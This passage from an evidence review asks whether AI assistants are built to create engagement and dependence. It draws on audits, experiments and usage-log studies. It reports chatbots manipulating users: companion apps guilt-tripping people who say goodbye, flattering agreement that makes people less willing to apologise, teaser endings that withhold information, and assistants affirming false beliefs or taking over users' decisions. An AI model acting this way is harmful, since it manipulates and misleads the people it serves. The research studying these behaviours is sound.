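However, the single rate combines very different sentences. Both "Come back anytime" and a chatbot telling the user that it has been waiting for them count as hooks. The first is a courtesy that shop assistants use every day, but customers would be alarmed to hear the second. A model could score badly just by being polite, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

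Hooks seem to become more prominent as conversations go on. For their second test, Huang and colleagues selected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no faults but a later one did. Judges and a manual review confirmed 273 faults, of which 126 were hooks and 67 were flattery, the next most common type. Researchers who look only at first replies will therefore miss many hooks.

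Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31% of checks on opening messages but 65% in this second test, which used longer conversations. GPT-4o did slightly better in the longer conversations than on opening messages. Every model had to continue from ChatGPT's earlier replies instead of its own, which might have put some at a disadvantage. But people do hold long conversations, and a developer that tunes its model only on opening messages could miss failures that appear later.

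### Questions before answers

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, came closer to testing whether assistants answer directly by default. They evaluated 25 models on six behaviours that they believed help people stay in control of their own decisions, such as encouraging learning and asking a clarifying question when a request lacks crucial information.

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages and rated their quality, and the researchers selected a varied set of 500. OpenAI's o3 then scored every reply, starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults. As a check, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The raters disagreed considerably, and o3's scores were closer to their average than a typical rater's scores were to the average of the other raters.

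The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%. This is a share of the available points, so it isn't quite the share of replies that asked a question. A model that asked about something minor lost four of its ten points. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% and almost never asked. The newest models tested at the time, GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

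Preference training tends to discourage questions, but these results show that developers can overcome this, at least on test prompts. But the habit of asking can be fragile. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far ahead of other models of its time, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant. The system prompts in real products add far more than that.

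The results on learning are more awkward for the companies. In these tests an imaginary user, usually a student, asks for guidance and asks not to be told the answer. One student wants to know why a measure of fit called adjusted R-squared keeps falling as they add variables to a statistical model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks for suggesting that the student add random variables to a small dataset and watch what happened, while Claude 3 Haiku got zero for explaining the reason.

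Most replies were more like Haiku's. A typical one explained in detail and then stated the answer at the end. The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's highest-scoring model, scored 42.9%.

In its guide for models, OpenAI justifies direct answers as a guess about what users want, but these students had said what they wanted. Guiding a student takes longer than answering, so an ingrained tendency to answer explains the failure better than a plan to maximise engagement. Sturgeon and colleagues also suspect that developers have optimised models to answer questions. Ignoring a paying customer's explicit request would be a poor way to keep students dependent, even if, as a critic could say, withholding practice has that effect.

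All these models now have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what people use today. On 5 May, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that its new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, gave more direct answers and asked "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". It didn't specify whether it meant questions before or after an answer. Removing questions after an answer would improve a model's score for hooks, but removing questions before one could lower its score for clarifying questions. The update could therefore be an improvement on flattery and hooks but a step back on direct answers.

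Assistants may also be too quick to answer when listening matters most. Guidance on crisis support puts listening and calming the person before information and solutions. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) simulated seven people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each talked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 28 conversations.

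All four models talked more than the person they were supposed to help. The ratio of talking to listening was 1.8 to 1.9 for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 3.3 for Mistral. The models also started solving problems before exploring the situation, Mistral about four times per conversation and the others about once or less.

This study is small and artificial, with 28 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the people seeking help, and none of the four models tested is current. But it does show the same habit of giving long replies full of advice in models from American, French and Chinese developers. Such replies are expensive to produce and give an upset person little reason to stay, so a company that wanted its assistant to build attachment would probably have trained it to listen instead.

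### ChatGPT's teaser endings

In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that replies kept ending with a hint of something more to come. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that people on Reddit and other forums called these endings annoying and engagement-driven. Some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

OpenAI displayed such endings in its own launch post for the model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The post, published on 3 March, sets answers from the old and new models side by side to show the improvement. Asked about the biggest signing of the baseball off-season, both models close with a line beginning "If you want, I can also". GPT-5.2 offers to discuss whether the deal helps competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". GPT-5.3 offers to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, and adds that this is "actually an interesting signal" about the league's future. OpenAI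 praised the new answer for its relevance and did not comment on its ending.

Thirteen days later, in its release notes for 16 March, OpenAI announced an update that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes include no figures and no explanation of how the phrasing had arisen.

The baseball ending is more clearly a hook than an ordinary offer of help, because the assistant hints at an interesting signal when it could have said what the signal was. An assistant that asks whether the user would like a recipe for six people instead of four can't know the answer. Huang and colleagues' instructions describe a cliffhanger similarly, as deliberately holding back something the chatbot could give at once.

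Advertising probably isn't why the teasers began. OpenAI started testing ads in February, about two months after GPT-5.2 came out, although it had been planning them for some time. Staff who had added the teasers deliberately to hold users would also be unlikely to choose them for a launch post. OpenAI's staff may have stopped noticing the teasers, or thought of them as good service.

The teaser endings could have come from any stage between training and the system prompt, and the quick correction doesn't show why OpenAI acted. Users were irritated and some were leaving, so a company would have removed the teasers whether it cared about users' time or only about retention.

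### Goodbyes in companion apps

An attempt to keep someone chatting is easiest to recognise just after they say they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots responded with a manipulative tactic 37% of the time. Some replies made the user feel guilty for going. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back.

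The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, and the chatbot either let them go or tried one of the tactics. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that used them might lose customers even if it kept people chatting longer.

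This is stronger evidence of manipulation than a count of hooks in ordinary replies, because someone who says goodbye has no outstanding request, so a plea to stay can hardly count as help. It doesn't prove what the developers intended. Companion chatbots play characters, and a model could have learned the behaviour from stories in which jealous lovers beg their partners to stay. But one of the six apps, Flourish, used none of the tactics, which shows that a developer can avoid them. A company that reads its chatbot's replies to goodbyes and doesn't change them has at least accepted their effect.

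De Freitas and colleagues did not test assistants in this study, so their 37% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. Huang and colleagues' definition of a hook includes guilt about a user's absence, but they count it together with harmless courtesies. For a direct comparison, researchers would need to say goodbye to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way and score the replies by the same rule.

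### What differences between models suggest about motive

EUDAIMONIA's results don't suggest that commercial pressure explains most of these faults, because the companies with the most to gain from engagement don't consistently have the worst models. OpenAI sells advertising and has celebrated its daily user count, yet GPT-6 Astra has the second-lowest violation rate. DeepSeek gives its models away for anyone to run, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro fails about three times as many checks. DeepSeek also runs its own chat service, so it has commercial motives too. Still, the ranking may reflect how much work each developer has put into removing these faults more than how much it would earn from them.

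The improvement between releases is more informative, because it shows what developers can control. xAI cut its rate from 67% to 14% in 19 months. It could in principle have trained Grok-4.7 on the audit's opening messages, which had been public since May 2026, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the two lowest rates in the longer conversations, which Huang and colleagues have kept private. A developer whose models stay at 60% therefore can't easily argue that the faults are unavoidable. It is choosing to leave them in, perhaps because it has other priorities or doesn't consider a friendly sign-off a fault.

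Some releases moved the other way. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how models respond when a user asks them to be a partner, a close friend or a personal adviser. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% for keeping their distance, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The researchers remark that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse. That suspicion is reasonable, and such a large drop deserves an explanation, but Anthropic might equally have decided that the older models lectured people, or changed something else without noticing the side effect. The transcripts can't show which of these happened.

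Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the overall violation rate of OpenAI's models in EUDAIMONIA fell from 40% to 27%, but the share of failed checks for slang, filler words and other imitations of human speech rose from 15.0% to 35.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have caused the increase by accident. A company trying to make users attached would have had little reason to reduce most of the other faults, although OpenAI would presumably have caught this one if it had been determined to prevent attachment.

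Auditors can at least tell when a behaviour changed. A reporter or a court can use a sudden drop between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4, or a sudden increase in teasers in a particular month, to work out which release to ask about and whose messages from those weeks to request.

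## Experiments with users: the effects of direct answers and of friction

A transcript shows that an assistant gave a finished answer, but not what the user could do alone afterwards. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, or to no assistant, and then test them without it. Experiments that compare two designs are the most useful for this dispute, because companies choose the design. Comparing an assistant with no assistant shows how much access harms people's performance on their own, but any design might cause the same harm.

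### Hints and finished answers in a high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbot designs with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023 each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, so copying a correct answer during practice raised a pupil's grade, as it does with graded homework.

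The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to help the pupil solve the problem and to follow the pupil's requests carefully. The third had a tutor version of the same model, with instructions to ask what the pupil had tried, give small hints and never reveal the full solution. These instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

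The table gives scores out of 100, based on the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each of the two chatbots is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

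Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutor version prevented nearly all of that loss. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than the textbook group.

The tutor also had the solution in its instructions, whereas the plain chatbot had to work it out and was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" The plain chatbot might therefore have done harm by teaching wrong methods. To test this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that it often got wrong with problems that it usually got right. Its reasoning errors lowered scores in practice but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Pupils seem to have copied the answers without absorbing the methods, and their most common messages simply asked for the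 answer. A cleaner experiment would have given both chatbots the solutions and varied only whether they revealed them.

Pupils sent more messages per problem to the tutor than to the plain chatbot, and spent 13% more time with it. A company that wanted long sessions would therefore have a reason to choose hints. However, these pupils were in a supervised classroom and could not open another website. At home, a pupil who got a hint might have switched to a chatbot that gave the answer.

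The pupils also misjudged the chatbots' effects on them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better, though they had not. A company that relied on its users' opinions would not detect the lost learning.

Because the exam came straight after practice, the experiment shows that pupils learned less from a session, not that they lost a skill they already had. The researchers also did not measure whether pupils came to need the chatbot.

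### People who ask for answers and people who ask for explanations

Other researchers have given people the same assistant and watched how they used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 American participants. For the first part of each trial, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, GPT-5 had been given the solutions in advance. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

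In all three trials, people who had used the assistant did worse without it than people who had never had it. In reading comprehension, they solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for the others. In the first trial on fractions, the scores were 57% and 74%, but part of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers had excluded people who could not do the practice problems, and the assistant could hide that inability. In a second trial, they tested everyone beforehand to fix this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

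Liu and colleagues also measured how often people gave up by counting skipped problems. In the reading trial, people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of problems, while the control group skipped 1%. In the fractions trial, which was better controlled, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence on persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence on scores.

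In that second trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the control group. This is weaker evidence for hints than it looks, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Another 12% reported not using it at all, and they solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked unaided. The likely explanation is that able or confident people tended to ignore the assistant, and that the three easy problems in the pretest were too crude to reveal the difference.

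Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew the programming language Python but had never used an add-on called Trio. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap reported in the paper as 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The largest gap was in finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors of their own and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

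Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and described six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
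| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The highest scores came from two people who took the finished code first and then questioned the assistant about it. If that result held in a larger group, it would complicate the case against direct answers, because the harm would come from stopping at the answer rather than from receiving it. Two people are too few to settle this. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so curious programmers may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. And the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, which encouraged them to hand the work to the assistant.

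Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research for the paper in a programme it runs. Anthropic, which sells Claude, therefore published evidence that an assistant can hinder learning. This is evidence against a plan to conceal the problem, but it also means that since January 2026 Anthropic cannot claim to be unaware of it.

Access to an assistant does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of experiments on the subject, describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. When tested without the assistant, people who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, enough to move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, whereas those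 who had asked it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The review also describes a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that people learn less when they take answers and move on. The evidence that changing the assistant would stop this is much weaker, because only the Turkish experiment randomly varied whether the assistant would give the answer. Liu and colleagues doubt that assistants which teach by asking questions would be more than a "band-aid", because people can still hand over so much else to AI.

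### Flattery and the wish to return

To study flattery, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the assistant's behaviour directly in two experiments on disputes between people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel involving a writer whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

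Participants who got the agreeable replies came away more convinced that they were right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 10%. Yet they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In both experiments they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The harm came from the chatbot's agreement with users rather than its friendly tone. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, so that some replies read like messages from a close friend and others like output from a machine. The tone made no difference to how right people felt. A company could therefore make its assistant sound less friendly without making its advice more honest. Participants also couldn't easily detect the flattery, since they called the flattering chatbot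 objective or fair about as often as the other one.

Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, which weakens them as evidence for the accusation. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the 13% may therefore reflect users' dislike of the harsh version rather than the appeal of the flattering one. A chatbot that calmly asked how the other person saw the quarrel might have been as popular as the flattering one.

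"Dependence" in the title is also a strong word for the result. Participants answered a question about future use after a single session of 12 to 20 minutes, and nobody checked whether they came back. At most, the result is evidence that people would return out of habit. It does make it more plausible that flattery helped raise GPT-4o's daily use.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because it encourages adoption and engagement. Their experiments support the premise that users like flattery, but they had no evidence about how any developer responds to that preference.

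### Making people stop and think

If quick answers lead people to think less, an obvious remedy is to slow them down. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI, set to misidentify that ingredient a quarter of the time, made suggestions.

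Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which make people engage with a problem before they can rely on help. One design showed the suggestion only when the person clicked a button, another required the person to make a first decision without it, and a third made the person wait 30 seconds for it.

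When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once. With the forcing designs this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so much of the overreliance remained. Across all questions, including the ones the AI got right, people did no better or worse with the forcing designs than with immediate suggestions.

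People resisted wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, though the dislike was mild on average. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking, so a company that added such a feature for everybody might do least for the people who most needed it.

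This was a 15-minute task with a fake AI, and a menu of ingredients is unlike a conversation. Recent work on chatbots has found much the same tension. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones:

- One accepted only requests of at least 20 words, and kept its replies to about half the length of the request.
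- One asked users to draft their own answer before it replied.
- One blurred its reply unless users held down four keys at once.
- One hid its reply again after 15 seconds.
- One wrote a single sentence at a time.
- One replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises.

All six designs made people feel that the writing was more their own, but they also made the work slower and more demanding. Only some helped people remember what they had written. The same obstacle could help some people think and hinder others, depending on what they were trying to do. With 24 participants and short tasks, the study is too small to rank the designs and cannot show whether people would put up with any of them for a month.

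Friction can reduce overreliance without being tiresome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts for reflection with 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The Assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most and added no mental load, but users found another prompt, WhatIf, more helpful. A company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked WhatIf, the less protective one, without intending to make them careless.

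### Questions that make people check less

A recent experiment gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot keeps users thinking by asking them questions before it answers. Critics of chatbots that answer directly by default often assume that it does. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, gave models credit in their audit for asking clarifying questions.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each person worked through three scenarios, which took about 17 minutes in total. The assistant recommended a plan straight away to half of the participants, but first asked the other half two questions about their preferences and then fitted the plan to their answers. In two of every three scenarios, the plan broke a requirement still visible on the screen.

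In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. It would then recommend a lock that suited the answer but took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
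| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The questions had made the plans fit people's tastes better, so people had less reason to ask for changes. But people also accepted more plans that arrived after the deadline, and a better fit with their tastes doesn't fix that problem.

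People accepted the whole plan 60% of the time when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant had not asked about. The second figure is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed a topic and seen their answer reflected in the reply, they treat the topic as settled. The personal fit of the text may have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

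The assistant's questions in this experiment, such as "Would you rather install it yourself?", gathered information for the assistant rather than making the user think. A guiding question, such as "Does this delivery date meet your deadline?", would do the latter. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions that prompted reasoning helped people spot flawed claims. The model that Wu and colleagues trained also asked mostly clarifying questions. Its users were more satisfied but may have become less watchful.

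The experiment does not show that clarifying questions are harmful. The share of people who noticed the errors was 40% with questions and 50% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants saw only one sort of error, in prepared replies of about 200 words. They also did not have to live in the flat or pay for the lock, and real stakes might make people check more carefully. But the experiment does weaken the case for treating questions as a sign of good intentions, because an assistant that asks more of them can please its users and look considerate to an auditor while still leaving people accepting more mistakes.

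### When the safer design is less popular

A company that releases whichever version its users rate higher would make the same choices from these experiments as one that secretly wants users who cannot manage without it. Both would release the more agreeable of the two chatbots in the flattery experiments and drop the 30-second wait. They would also add questions about users' preferences, which raise satisfaction and lower people's guard. Somebody comparing the finished products could not tell which company wanted dependent users.

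The experiments therefore weaken critics' frequent argument that a company which knew of a safer design and didn't use it must have wanted the harm, since users may have disliked that design. The experiments also weaken the companies' usual defence, because they show that users' liking a product is poor evidence that it serves them. People rated flattering advice higher even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel, and pupils who had learned less did not notice.

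If a design both protected users and pleased them, the first imaginary company would have every reason to promote it, and the second would have reason to hide it. The hint-giving tutor might be such a design, since pupils believed it had helped them and used it more. But those pupils never had to choose between the tutor and the plain chatbot, and none of these experiments let people choose between hints and finished answers and then measured both their preferences and their learning.

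A company's knowledge also matters. A developer could run the Turkish experiment on its own product within a school term. If exam scores fell and it kept giving pupils the plain chatbot because they rated it higher, it would be knowingly accepting a harm, even though it was only giving its users what they liked.

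## Records of real use: what people ask for and what they rate highly

In the experiments, researchers decided which assistant each person got, while records of ordinary conversations show what people ask for when they choose for themselves. Companies can use such records to argue that users already want the work done for them and that the assistant only does what they ask. Critics can reply that people learn what to ask for from what an assistant provides.

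### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI. A model classified one message from each conversation by what the user wanted, using the messages just before it as context. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as an explanation of the difference between correlation and causation. "Doing" means requesting something to be produced mainly by ChatGPT, such as an email or computer code. "Expressing" covers remarks that request neither.

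| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Late June 2025 | 52% | 35% | 14% |
| Work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |

In July 2024, asking and doing were about equal. The share of doing then fell, though one might expect it to rise if ChatGPT were teaching people to hand over more of their work. Some of the fall may reflect programmers moving to specialised coding tools, which the study did not cover.

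The categories are also a poor measure of how much thinking people hand over to ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked it to edit, translate or rework text the user supplied, so the user had often done some of the thinking. OpenAI interprets the figures as showing that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That may be true, but people can also let an advisor think for them. Someone who asks whether to take a job may be handing over the whole decision, and that request counts as asking.

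Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10% of messages. This shows a large demand for help with learning, but it doesn't show whether people then tried the next problem on their own. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, but that was about 50 million of the roughly 2.6 billion messages sent each day in June 2025.

Chatterji and colleagues also had a model judge from the user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. Asking was rated higher than doing. By topic, self-expression did best, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. A company that followed only satisfaction would therefore have reason to favor small talk and personal conversation. Part of the gap is probably because people can see at once when code doesn't run or a picture has the wrong number of fingers,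 while failures in a pleasant chat are less obvious.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives newer figures, with less detail in the text. It reports that people are more than twice as likely to request output at work as outside it, and that asking is still the largest category outside work. These figures compare use in two settings and don't show the change over time that the title suggests.

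OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is more useful for this dispute. It followed people who signed up between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because the count includes every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can only go up. The increase in messages suggests that people don't arrive with all their requests in mind. But like a retention figure, it can't show whether they are finding ChatGPT more useful or losing the habit of managing without it.

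OpenAI's public statistics contain almost nothing about schoolchildren and homework, which are central to the accusation. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and those who had opted out of having their messages used for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes the company's education products and acknowledges that it therefore understates educational use. There are ordinary reasons for these exclusions, such as privacy.

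### Students who ask for the answer

In an April 2025 report on university students, Anthropic sorted 574,740 conversations by whether the student wanted a problem solved or something written, and by whether the student went about it directly or worked through it with Claude. Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, describes direct problem solving as seeking straightforward answers to academic questions. According to The Decoder, each of the four combinations accounted for between 23% and 29% of conversations, and 47% of conversations were direct, with little back-and-forth.

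Some of the direct requests were clearly not for help with studying. Students asked Claude for answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning and to English tests, and had it reword assignments to get past plagiarism detectors. Students don't need to be lured into making such requests. But The Decoder points out that Claude also did much of the thinking in the collaborative conversations, for example when it explained a probability problem step by step. So students weren't thinking for themselves in all of the 53% of conversations that were collaborative.

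The 47% also doesn't measure how many students wanted only an answer. Claude gives the solution at once by default, which leaves little to discuss and makes conversations short and one-sided. Some of these students might have accepted a hint if Claude had offered one. Others may have struggled with the problem for an hour first, or wanted to check their own result. Anthropic would have had to vary Claude's first reply to separate these cases.

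### Handing over judgement

Personal decisions raise the same question with higher stakes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two co-authors came from outside the company. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user in one of three ways:

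- Reality distortion: the user comes to believe something false, as when Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters, for example whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user has Claude make or carry out a decision that ought to express the user's own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

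A transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. A small model first removed conversations where the harms were unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated signs of attachment and dependence, such as a user writing that they couldn't get through the day without Claude.

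Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential for reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,500 |

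The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% for software development. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

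These are also shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who depends on Claude may have dozens of conversations a week but mention the dependence in only one, or never. The severe cases are still recognisable. People asked whether to shower or eat first, dismissed family and therapists as no help, and worried about running out of messages.

The study provides little evidence on whether assistants weaken people's skills. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is people who navigate by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars. A pupil who has an assistant solve every equation would mostly be rated "none" for disempowerment, so the low rates don't show that students who use chatbots for homework are keeping their skills.

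#### Who starts it

In all three kinds of distortion, users usually asked for the kind of reply they got. They wrote "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the reply with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that users were "voluntarily ceding" control and Claude was complying, not pushing them in a certain direction.

This conclusion is convenient for the company that sells Claude, but the transcripts support it as a description of single conversations. It doesn't fully explain where the wish came from. A person who asks for the exact words to send to an ex-partner may have learned from fifty earlier replies that Claude will supply them, and the study couldn't detect such learning because it looked at each conversation separately. Also, a professional isn't expected simply to comply when a distressed client says "tell me what to do."

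Users' wishes alone don't easily explain why moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers measured this trend in more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The potential for disempowerment also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the increase wasn't only due to people discussing relationships more often.

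The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. In the audit by Sturgeon and colleagues, the Claude 4 models were also much more willing than their predecessors to act as a user's partner or close friend. This is a reason to investigate whether the new models caused the rise, but it doesn't prove that they did. The rise happened over months rather than all at once on the release date, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would have had a reason to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the remaining rated conversations.

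#### Ratings at the time and after acting

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. But ratings were well below average when users appeared to have adopted Claude's values as their own, or to have sent messages that didn't feel like theirs. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or blamed Claude for making them do stupid things. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they still believed it.

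The high ratings at the time are stronger evidence than the later reversal. The researchers didn't ask the same people to rate their conversations again later. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The high ratings also fit the experiments in which people preferred flattering advice. A company that trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be rewarding some of the conversations that users later regret.

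Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training would do this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used scores from one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. Selecting replies this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not counteract it either. This result fits neglect better than a deliberate plan to make users dependent.

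### Flattery in personal advice

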